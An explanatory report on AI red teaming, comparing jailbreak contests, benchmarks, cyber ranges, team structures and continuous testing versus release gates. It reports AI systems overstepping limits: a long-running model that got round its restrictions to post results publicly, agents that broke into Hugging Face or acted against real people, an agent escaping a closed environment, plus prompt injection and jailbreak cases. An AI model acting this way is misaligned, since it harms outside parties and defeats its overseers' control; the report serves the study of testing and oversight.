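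The company also uses attacks from these contests in its own tests. By early December 2026 the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time on the chemical test and 2.9 per cent on the biological one, compared with 5.7 and 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon.

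The contest is red teaming, and the tests built from stored attacks are safety benchmarks. The same text can be part of both at different times. A competitor writes it to get past one particular model, and Gray Swan later sends it to a model released six months afterwards without adapting it to that model.

Gray Swan keeps the benchmark items private so they stay out of training data. The attacks in each test are still fixed, but new contests help keep the collection up to date. Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024, or roughly one every six weeks.

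Keeping the test items secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for ambiguous requests or poor coverage. They have to trust a company that, according to Kahn, also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release.

### Questions that models get wrong

A benchmark can also consist entirely of questions that models have failed. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started from social media posts showing leading models making elementary mistakes, then wrote similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

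This filter is less strict than it sounds. If all five models answer a question correctly 95 per cent of the time, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one wrong answer in their 20 combined tries (1 − 0.95^20), so the question will probably stay in.

Kelly and colleagues wrote variants of each question, such as the same puzzle with different names, and at least one model had to get each variant wrong too. They dropped questions they found ambiguous and any that fewer than three of four people could answer. This left 544 questions in 136 families of four.

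They tested 18 models, taking six answers to every question. The ordinary score is the share of answers that are right. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four for each question in a family. If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying this figure for the four questions gives the family's score. With five right answers out of six, the chance is 5/15, or a third. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right therefore has an ordinary score of 96 per cent and a consistency score of only 33 per cent.

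| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The consistency score resembles a red team's test of whether a persistent opponent will succeed at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 2.2 per cent chance of giving a wrong answer on one try and a 7.6 per cent chance of giving at least one over a family's 16 tries.

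*Humanity's First Exam* is still a benchmark because it has no opponent, most of its questions are unrelated to harm, and every model gets the same ones. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions before 16 of the 18 models came out, although they used answers from models they later tested to help decide which questions to drop.

Kelly and colleagues caution that they chose tasks to expose blind spots and did not sample everyday requests, so an ordinary user of GPT-6.2 Astra shouldn't expect 2.2 per cent of its answers to be wrong. But a red team's findings have the same limitation, because red teams also look where a system is weak.

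Other benchmark writers filter questions in a similar way. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a collection of mathematics problems that included a question only if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Hardly anyone would call that red teaming, because selecting items that models fail is a normal way to make a test hard enough to be useful.

### When the model is the attacker

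The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into computer networks. It uses simulated networks called cyber ranges, which experts build with a chain of weaknesses. The model starts with some access and has to carry out the whole attack by itself. The ranges have generally lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms.

Zero Energy is the hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised it in every completed run, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs.

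AISI wanted to know what the models could do, not whether its own simulated network was secure, even though the network is what fails in the exercise. AISI set every model the same task, and only the models adapted. By a simple checklist, this would still be the most convincing red-team exercise of all, because the attacker adapts, the target is a whole system, and the routes in aren't on any list.

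A cyber range is a capability benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would call it a capability assessment, a test of whether a model has abilities that could increase the risk of severe harm. If a bank used the same model to attack its own network and report the weaknesses, that would be red teaming, with the bank as the target.

Ranges also go out of date, as other benchmarks do. Two models now succeed in every completed run on Zero Energy, so their success rates there can't show which is the better attacker. Agents from the red-teaming firm Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), which quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the firm.

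AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the Zero Energy result doesn't show whether a criminal could get the public version to attack anyone. Finding that out requires a separate test in which people try to defeat the safeguards, because a model's skill at cyberattacks doesn't determine how strong its safeguards are. OpenAI treats capability testing and safeguard testing as separate work. It scaled up its safeguard testing when it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how AISI also assessed GPT-5.5's safeguards separately from the benchmarks and cyber ranges.

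Some tests in which the model is the attacker do red-team it. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with something the target relies on, such as a software component. Nobody had authorised these attacks, so each one was a failure by the model. AISI's website lists this work under "Red Team" and Zero Energy under "Cyber & Autonomous Systems", which matches the difference between the tests, although a website's categories are weak evidence.

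### Testing without an opponent

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their framework "does not assume adversarial intent". When Microsoft's testers played users in distress, they could respond to what the chatbot had just written. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe the scenario for such tests, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harm to the user by severity.

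Suppose one tester plays a grieving widow and gets a reply that encourages self-harm, and another gets the same reply by using a jailbreak. It makes more sense to call both exercises red teaming, and to state in each case whom the tester was imitating, than to count only the second. Both testers were deliberately looking for ways the chatbot could cause harm, and both could follow up on a worrying answer. A definition that requires an opponent would exclude the first exercise, although the first failure is arguably more serious.

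Someone who prefers the security definition can reply that exploratory testing already covers the widow's case, so the definition of red teaming need not be broadened to include it. That would be reasonable if companies used both terms consistently. But under the security definition, a firm could satisfy a red-teaming requirement by testing only against attackers, and so miss most of the harm to vulnerable users.

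Microsoft's test of gender stereotypes in pictures of secretaries and bosses combined a small amount of red teaming with a small benchmark. Red teamers chose prompts that left the people's gender open and seemed likely to reveal a problem. The benchmark part was measuring how often the pictures for each prompt showed a given gender. If 40 of the 50 pictures for a prompt showed a female secretary, the estimate would be 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Another team could repeat the measurement with a different image generator and compare the results.

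### A finding kept as a regression test

Suppose a red teamer discovers that the email assistant obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations. The developer fixes the fault, saves the invitation, and sends it to the assistant again after every change. The invitation came from red teaming, but rerunning it is a regression test, because the developer is checking that a known fault hasn't returned, not looking for new ones.

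Such tests are cheap and evidently not universal. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model also worked on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that the attack needed no changes at all. A regression test with that jailbreak would very probably have failed before the release. (It would have helped only if somebody had then acted on the result.)

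Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the fix may only have taught the model to recognise one wording. Borrowing an idea from *Humanity's First Exam*, the developer could also save three reworded versions of the invitation and run all four several times. If the assistant still failed on 5 per cent of runs, 16 runs would have a 56 per cent chance of catching at least one failure, compared with 5 per cent for a single run. The developer would still need a fresh search to find out whether the assistant also obeys instructions in, say, attached documents.

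### Which criteria hold up

The table applies three of the proposed differences to these cases.

| Case | Does the tester imitate an opponent? | Do inputs change in response to the system? | Can testers report failures nobody listed? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | A tool for either activity |
| HarmBench | Yes | For some attacks | No | A benchmark that contains automated red teaming |
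| Scale AI's 1,849 prompts | Yes | No | No | Safety benchmark |
| Gray Swan's contests | Yes | Yes | Mostly no, since rules define a break | Red teaming |
| Tests built from Gray Swan's stored attacks | Yes | No | No | Safety benchmark |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | No | No | No | Reliability benchmark |
| AISI's cyber ranges | No, the model is the attacker | No, only the model adapts | No | Capability benchmark |
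| Distressed-user conversations | No | Yes | Yes | Red teaming |
| Gender-bias images | No | No | No | A small benchmark |
| The saved invitation | Only when first written | No | No | Regression test |

The presence of an opponent is a poor way to tell red teaming from benchmarking. Scale AI's prompts imitate attackers but form a benchmark. The distressed-user conversations are still best described as red teaming, even though they have no attacker. Red teaming usually involves an opponent, and a threat model improves most exercises, but neither is essential.

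The most open-ended red teaming is distinguished by testers' freedom to report failures that were not listed in advance. Requiring this freedom of all red teaming would be too strict, because it would exclude a contest in which thousands of people attack models in any way they can think of, only because the organisers had defined what counts as a win.

Adaptation distinguishes red teaming better than the other criteria. Testers can choose later inputs based on earlier responses in every red-teaming case in the table, but not in any pure benchmark. The cyber ranges show that the criterion must also specify that the tester is the one who adapts, and that the aim is to make the tested system fail.

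The kind of evidence produced and the type of system tested also don't distinguish red teaming from benchmarks. Gray Swan's contests and benchmarks both produce percentages, and its contests test agents with tools, as many benchmarks do.

### Searching and scoring

These results suggest drawing the boundary between two activities, searching and scoring. Searching means choosing inputs based on earlier results to find a failure. Scoring means applying a fixed rule to a set of results to get a figure that others can compare. Tools and datasets belong to neither side, since they can be used for both activities. PyRIT can search and score, and an attack found by searching in a contest can later become part of a scored test.

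This proposal explains why the disputed cases are confusing. Most of them involve both searching and scoring, one after the other, and people name the whole exercise after the part they care about. The proposal also fits the red teams that report success rates, which Chouldechova and colleagues describe as growing in number. These teams search first and then score, and either part can succeed when the other fails.

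Some tests blur the boundary because they score the search for an attack. FAR.AI calls its AI Security Leaderboard a benchmark, but ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Producing these figures requires a search. The search and the measurement are still separable, since the testers look for a working attack and then record its price, but that price depends on how well they searched. A more skilled team might have found a cheaper attack, so $300 is an upper limit on the cost of breaking either of the first two models.

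Most searches also involve scoring. An automated attacker grades each attempt to decide what to try next, and a human red teamer does much the same using their own judgment. The definition has to distinguish grades that guide the search from grades that go into a published result, even though a single program may use the same judge for both.

Searching for failures isn't unique to red teaming either. The mathematicians in Leipzig looked for problems that models would get wrong, and programmers look for bugs. The broadest definitions count all of this as red teaming, which makes the term nearly useless. Limiting it to searches for harmful or exploitable failures excludes the mathematicians, but people can still dispute which failures are harmful. For example, miscounting a mug is trivial in a quiz, but the same kind of error could matter a great deal in a hospital pharmacy.

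The most practical difficulty is that a search can be very small. A tester who rewords three prompts after seeing the replies has technically searched, and so has a team that spends six months on the same product. A regulator who requires only "adaptive" testing could get just the three reworded prompts. The regulator would also have to ask who searched, for how long, with what access, and what they were allowed to count as a failure. A benchmark score needs less of this explanation, because anyone with the same items and scoring rule can run the test again.

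## Whether adversarial probing needs its own team

Searching for failures can be a distinct activity without needing a separate team with its own people, budget and reporting line. Reviewing code is different from writing it, but software companies usually have programmers review each other's work instead of setting up a review department. Separate groups can also do similar work. An exam board is independent of the schools whose pupils it tests, even though it asks much the same questions as teachers do. The case for a separate red team therefore has to rest on something other than the differences between red teaming and benchmarks.

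### Blind spots and incentives

People who test a product they built tend to miss the same faults they missed while building it. Suppose the email assistant's developers miss 30 per cent of its serious faults, and a second group of testers also misses 30 per cent. If the two groups' oversights are unrelated, only 9 per cent of the faults will escape both (0.3 × 0.3), but if both groups miss the same faults, 30 per cent will still escape.

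The builders' assumptions are a reason to have other people probe the system, but those people needn't belong to a different department. A red team of former developers with its own manager could share most of those assumptions, while a developer borrowed from an unrelated product might not.

Builders also have reasons not to look too hard for faults, since a serious one may delay a launch they have promised, and they will have to fix it. A separate team isn't bound by the product's deadlines, but it still works for a company that wants to launch. Feffer and colleagues suspect that this conflict of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked.

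*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and on observation of three public events, points out that auditors and red teamers mean different things by independence. An auditor must have no conflict of interest with the company under audit. A red team's job is to help the organisation it tests, so it needs "independence of mind", the freedom to reach its own conclusions. An employee can have this freedom but may lose it over time. Testers need to know a product well enough to tell where to begin, but if they know it too well they become complacent and look for familiar failures.

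An official role can make disagreement easier. Majumdar and colleagues mention Ipcha Mistabra, a unit that Israeli intelligence set up after its failures in the 1973 Yom Kippur War to challenge prevailing assumptions. Someone assigned to argue the other side risks less by doing so than a colleague who volunteers an objection the week before a launch. A separate team also makes it easier to plan for the psychological harm that testers can suffer from repeated exposure to disturbing material.

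### Three kinds of expertise

The practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* wanted red teams to have AI, domain and cultural expertise. AI expertise covers how models work and where they are likely to fail. Domain expertise is knowledge of the field in which people will use the product. For a medical AI system, one interviewee was more concerned about wrong medical advice than swear words, and recognising wrong advice takes medical experts. Cultural expertise is knowledge of what a particular group of people would find offensive or harmful.

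Few development teams have all three, which is a good reason to bring in other people. It is a weaker reason to form a permanent team, which won't have all three either, since a company might need doctors for one product and election officials for the next.

Who is on the team matters most when people disagree about what counts as harm, and much of the research concerns such cases. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with risks that people may define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks on which people largely agree, such as leaks of private information.

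Researchers seem to get little outside help with these judgements. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming. One had trouble deciding whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he did his research. Another, building a test about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

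These interviews provide little evidence about red teams inside companies. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited took part. But ten interviewees had reused existing datasets, and people who do that often adopt those datasets' definitions of harm, so one group's narrow judgement can spread to many later tests.

A fix can also cause new problems if its testers lack the relevant expertise. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Observers generally blamed a hidden fix that added diversity terms to users' requests to correct an earlier bias. A historian testing that fix would probably have found the problem quickly.

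### Who can delay a release

A red team's findings are of little use unless they reach somebody who can act on them. Feffer and colleagues studied six early exercises, which covered models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first versions of Claude. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold a model. This doesn't prove that the companies were wrong, since some of the models were already public and the developers may have fixed the worst faults in the others. However, the companies often gave no details of their fixes and had no standard way to report the results, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes worked.

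Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They still see value in red teaming, which in every case they studied revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want companies to answer a list of questions about each exercise, including what incentives the testers had, who is responsible for fixes, and how anyone will check that the fixes worked.

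Some of this has changed since 2024. ISO is drafting standards for red teaming, Gray Swan publishes results from its contests, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models that it has no commercial interest in releasing. But the US order requiring some developers to report red-team results is no longer in force. Companies and researchers still use "red teaming" for both fixed lists of prompts and adaptive attacks, so the wide variation that Feffer and colleagues found remains.

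The GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests that a team's access to a decision-maker matters more than its place on the organisation chart. OpenAI already had expert testers who had doubts about the update. It later promised to let such doubts block a release, a change that did not require a new team.

Sometimes the person who could fix a fault works for another company. One interviewee who trains models complained that the people who know how to reduce harm are far upstream of those with the power to do it. If the email assistant's developer rents its language model from a larger firm, the developer's red team can get the link filter changed but can't get the model retrained. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a workshop where policy specialists recommended a central body to receive reports of AI problems,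 modelled on the emergency response teams that already do this for computer security. Majumdar and colleagues propose letting companies subscribe to such reports by label, so that Meta, for example, would hear of any flaw reported in Llama 3.3.

### Teams that test only the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on individual models and neglect the wider system. They want red teams to work at seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For the email assistant, a red team might ask at the design stage how to warn users that a summary could be wrong, and at retirement what will happen to the messages in old backups. Majumdar and colleagues present no new data, and they concede that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI.

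The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* partly support the complaint that red teams neglect the wider system. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners tested models with single messages, and only three studied longer conversations. But the researchers recruited people who worked on language tasks and left out projects centred on security exploits, computer code or images, so the study can't show how many red teams have this problem.

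The complaint applies to a team that first sees a product shortly before launch, whether or not the team is separate. A separate team could attend design meetings from the start, but the more it attends, the more of the developers' assumptions it is likely to absorb.

### Outside experts

Outside experts don't answer to a manager who wants to launch, so they may be more willing to recommend stopping a release. In a survey cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98 per cent of respondents agreed that the leading AI laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But outsiders usually have no power to stop a release, and the developer often pays them and decides what access they get. One of the experts interviewed for *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* suggested paying outsiders from public and charitable funds instead.

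Confidentiality agreements can keep a safety problem from the one organisation that could fix it. Contractors told the interviewers that they often chose not to discuss a problem with the company that had hired them, because doing so might prevent them from speaking or writing about it later.

Companies rarely told contractors what they had done about the findings. One contractor learned only that the developer might use the team's prompts to update its safety filters. Most of these interviews took place in 2023, and practice may have improved since.

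### What the public found

Public exercises bring in people whom developers and consultancies would not normally hire. Community college students took part at DEF CON in 2023, and one who asked a model about her small home town in India got only a general answer. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined AI specialists to compare five leading models' answers to election questions. At an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, a model could not answer a participant's questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir.

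Developers probably would not have thought to ask about Oscarville or the Indian town. Such gaps are rarely dangerous in themselves, but they show that a model may lack information about some of its users, which matters more if those users ask it for advice.

The events left several problems unresolved. The organisers at DEF CON gave participants a list of 21 kinds of failure to look for. Such lists help beginners, but one practitioner had noticed that testers tend to stick to them. An AI governance expert objected that many recruits to red teaming had no training in testing, and asked why anyone should trust their results. A student who took part at DEF CON worried that companies were using the event to harvest data. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* adds that the public can test only finished systems, so it has no say in how developers design them.

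*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public exercises from late 2024. In September and October, 457 people enrolled in an online exercise, open to any adult living in the United States, to attack the kinds of application in NIST's pilot study, such as a meal planner. Later in October, a team chosen from the 30 highest scorers met at a security conference to test office software from four developers. Singapore's exercise tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

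The Singapore exercise produced data for new benchmarks. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the approach gives meaningful results and that most countries developing AI could adopt it. Several of them work for organisations that ran the exercises, so they are not neutral judges. Their short paper also doesn't report how many failures each exercise found.

Choosing the conference team by contest scores may also have affected its findings. High scorers are good at breaking stated rules, but they may be no better than anyone else at noticing harms those rules don't cover. The organisers have also not named the exercise's partner in the US government, which is awkward for an exercise meant to increase public oversight.

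### Whether everyone else stops looking

A separate team could make the rest of the company less careful. Developers who know that specialists will attack the product may leave all adversarial thinking to them, and the specialists can't find everything.

Something similar may have happened in ordinary software. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* reports that in the mid-2000s web companies began releasing new versions more often and relying on users and outside hackers to report flaws, while traditional QA declined. Faster releases were probably the main cause, so this doesn't prove that outside testers made insiders careless. Kennedy and colleagues describe a more direct parallel among firms that build applications on other companies' models. Some may not red team their applications at all because they trust the underlying model to be safe enough, but the application's own tools or data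 can also be at fault.

Abolishing the separate team would not necessarily help. If every developer is responsible for thinking like an attacker but nobody has time set aside for it, developers will probably put features with deadlines first. Majumdar and colleagues recommend keeping the red team and pairing it with a dedicated blue team to work on defence throughout the system's life. They also want managers, lawyers and risk staff to learn to question a design in the same way.

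A company can check whether its developers rely too heavily on the red team by counting how many of the team's findings are faults that a routine check would have caught, like the outdated component in Microsoft's video service. If 15 out of 20 are, the developers need better routine tests. If only two are, the developers are probably doing their share of the testing.

### Three arrangements compared

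The table compares a separate team inside the company with testers embedded in the product team and with outsiders.

| | Separate team | Embedded testers | Outside team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | Good, if the team sees plans as well as finished products | Best | Often limited to what the developer provides |
| Independence | Free of the product's deadlines but not of the company's interests | Weak, because testers share the developers' manager and deadlines | Strongest, unless the team depends on the developer for future work |
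| Expertise | Usually strong in AI and security | Mostly the same as the developers' | The company can choose it to suit the product |
| Power to delay a release | Only if the company grants it | Little, though testers can get small faults fixed at once | Usually none |
| Likely weakness | Other staff leave adversarial thinking to it | Testers adopt the developers' assumptions | The team never learns what happened to its findings |

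Feffer and colleagues suggest mixing inside and outside testers, provided the company must disclose what they recommended and what it did in response. For a large developer whose models reach millions of people, this seems better than relying on inside testers, outside testers or disclosure alone. But a company that had to publish every finding might arrange easier tests, just as some organisations have taken machines offline before ordinary computer security tests to avoid embarrassing results.

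A 20-person company that sells the email assistant probably can't afford a permanent red team, but it can get most of the benefits without one. It could ask a developer who didn't work on the assistant to play the scammer, and hire a security specialist for a week. Both would need permission to report serious findings directly to whoever can postpone the launch. The company would still lack the experience a permanent team gains from attacking many products.

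None of these studies compared the three arrangements on the same product. A large company could compare them by planting the same weaknesses in three copies of a product and giving an embedded, a separate and an outside team equal time to find them. It should also record how many real faults each team finds and how many the developers repair. A team that finds ten faults and gets two repaired has probably done less good than one that finds five of similar severity and gets them all repaired.

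## Continuous programmes and tests before release

A red team's usefulness also depends on when it works. A pre-deployment gate requires a system to pass set tests before release. In a continuous programme, red teaming goes on through development and use, and the findings lead to fixes and new tests. A company can do both, but it has to decide how to divide its effort between the periods before and after launch.

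### Five reasons to keep testing

The case for a continuous programme has five premises:

1. The system changes after release.
2. Attackers learn.
3. Use puts the system in settings that nobody tested.
4. Repairs create new faults.
5. A system can do harm before release.

AI products change after release. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) lists updated models, altered safeguards, new integrations and new data flows. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells red teaming, but nobody seriously disputes the list.

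Developers can test such changes unevenly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions over several months before its launch, according to OpenAI's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. By April 2025, OpenAI was reserving red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and its account of that month's sycophantic update to GPT-4o doesn't mention any red teaming of the update.

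This premise supports only testing after every change, which a company could do with a series of gates. The company needs something more for changes that it doesn't know about or thinks too small to test. For example, the email assistant's developer rents its language model, so the supplier could alter the model while the developer's own code stayed the same.

Attackers' progress is a better argument for testing on a regular schedule, because it can make a product less safe even if the product has not changed. Britain's AISI has found "universal jailbreaks", which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every frontier model it has tested, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. Some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat. A model that withstands a two-week test may therefore fail after launch, when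 attackers have no time limit and can spend two months on it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example of the third premise. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods and gave some employees monitored access to it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It was told to post some results only in the company's internal chat, but a conflicting set of instructions directed it to post them on a public website. It spent about an hour getting round its restrictions and posted the results there. The tests OpenAI had used before allowing access hadn't captured this kind of behaviour.

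OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new adversarial tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. It then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. The company doesn't say how many were caught or missed, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

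Monitoring, not red teaming, revealed these failures. They are a reason to monitor products in use and tell the red team what goes wrong. A red team that continues after launch would gain much less if it never heard about incidents.

### Attack, repair and attack again

Microsoft tested its Phi-3 language models in what Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles". Over several rounds, the red team attacked a model, the developers repaired the weaknesses, and the red team attacked the repaired version. According to the paper, the process is repeated because one round is unlikely to make a model sufficiently hard to break and because repairs can introduce new risks.

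For example, suppose the developer trains the email assistant to ignore commands in emails. The new version might also leave out a bank's genuine request that the customer change a password. A red team that only retried the old attacks would miss this problem and report that the repair had worked.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose each round finds a share d of the remaining faults, the developers repair all of those, and each repair creates r new faults on average. The share of faults left after k rounds is

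[1 − d(1 − r)]^k.

If a model starts with 16 serious faults and each round finds and repairs half of them, four rounds leave one fault, provided the repairs create no new ones. If every fourth repair creates a new fault (r = 0.25), four rounds leave between two and three. If every repair creates a new fault, the total stays at 16 however many rounds the company runs.

Nobody seems to have measured r for a large language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many of the faults in later rounds came from earlier repairs, so the Phi-3 case shows that Microsoft found repetition useful, but it doesn't show that repairs often do damage. It also doesn't show that red teaming must continue after release, because these rounds were part of making the models safe enough to release. Anyone can download Phi-3's weights, so Microsoft had good reason to do as many rounds as it could before release.

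### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their skill at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the safeguards on the models so that it could test them fully, and nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

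A pre-release check couldn't have prevented this. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*.

Government testers had a similar problem. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations "took sustained action against real people" beyond their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered its evaluation design. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

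These incidents are strong evidence that safety work must begin before release, but they don't straightforwardly support more testing, because in both the test itself caused the harm. Suppose each run of a dangerous evaluation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting out of control. A single campaign of 80 runs has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one accident. At twenty runs a week, or 1,040 a year, the chance rises to about 65 per cent over the year. A company that wants to run such tests continuously first needs a gate that the test environment must pass.

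### How long a fault goes unnoticed

The benefit of frequent testing is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a fault appears at a random time, the company tests every T days, and each test has an independent probability d of finding the fault. The next test is on average T/2 days away. The average number of tests that miss the fault before one finds it is (1 − d)/d, and each miss adds another T days. The mean delay is therefore

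T/2 + T(1 − d)/d,

which simplifies to T(1/d − 1/2).

| Chance that a test finds the fault | Mean delay, test every 91 days | Mean delay, test every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 days | 4.3 days |
| 50% | 137 days | 10.5 days |
| 10% | 865 days | 67 days |
| 5% | 1,775 days | 137 days |

Suppose a new fault in the email assistant lets through 1 per cent of the 1,000 hostile messages that customers receive each month. If each test has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the fault, about 45 scams would succeed before quarterly tests found it, compared with three or four for weekly tests. More would succeed while the fault was being repaired.

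In the table, a weekly test with a 5 per cent chance of finding the fault takes as long on average as a quarterly test with a 50 per cent chance. If a company splits its quarterly exercise into 13 weekly ones that together have the same 50 per cent chance, each has a 5.2 per cent chance, and the mean delay falls only from 137 days to 131. Testing more often helps a great deal when the company does more testing overall or can automate it cheaply, but very little when the company only divides the same work into smaller tests.

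The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the developer tests the assistant every week with the same 300 benchmark emails, which can reveal half of all possible faults. The developer will find that half after 3.5 days on average and will never find the rest. Putting the 50 per cent detection rate into the formula would wrongly give a mean delay of 10.5 days for all faults. A programme has to keep changing its tests to get the full benefit of repeating them.

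When software can recognise a failure as it happens, monitoring catches it much sooner than any test schedule would. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, so most of the delay came after detection. It has since described a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. Somebody still has to decide to give that instruction, but OpenAI now also pauses the work automatically when a monitor detects internet access.

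A gate, which is a test of every change before customers receive it, reduces exposure by catching faults before release. If the gate finds half of the new faults, those faults do no harm to customers. The mean delay across all faults that come with a change then falls from 137 days to 68 with quarterly tests after release, and from 10.5 days to about five with weekly ones. The gate does not protect against attacks invented later.

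### The case for a gate

A gate can stop a release, whereas a red team that reports every month to a busy engineering department can correctly identify faults without getting them fixed. A company that has committed to a gate must either fix a serious fault or openly decide to ignore it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks.

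Gates also make clear who is responsible for a release. Under the same framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. If the company releases a dangerous model, outsiders know whom to ask about it. In a continuous programme, a fault can remain unrepaired without anyone deciding to accept it.

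A release gate also gives everyone a deadline. Developers are likely to fix a fault faster when it is delaying a launch than when the product is already earning money. After launch, a fix may inconvenience paying customers, and the people who built the feature may have moved to another project.

The argument for testing before release is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall the copies or force their owners to install a repair, so if later red teaming finds a fault, the developer can warn users but can't reliably remove it. If a round of testing finds half of the faults, one round before release leaves the other half in the released model. Four independent rounds, with every discovered fault fully repaired, would leave about 6 per cent.

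Developers also cannot undo some failures of hosted models. When OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on a public website, the company quickly closed the post. But the results concerned a public contest in training small models, and other entrants had already read them and used the method. This did little harm, but a description of a new weapon would have spread in the same way.

A continuous programme has no natural pass mark. Because testing never finishes, a company can always say it is still learning, and it may release a product early on the ground that it will catch faults later. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi makes a related complaint about OpenAI's long-running model. Thezvi argues that studying failures can help a company find the underlying problem, but that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it patches each symptom in turn.

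### What gates cannot settle

A defender of continuous programmes can reply that release gates don't have a natural pass mark either. "Sufficiently minimised" is a judgement, and the people making that judgement work for a company that wants to launch. A stricter rule, such as requiring that no red teamer find a universal jailbreak, would have blocked every frontier model that AISI has tested.

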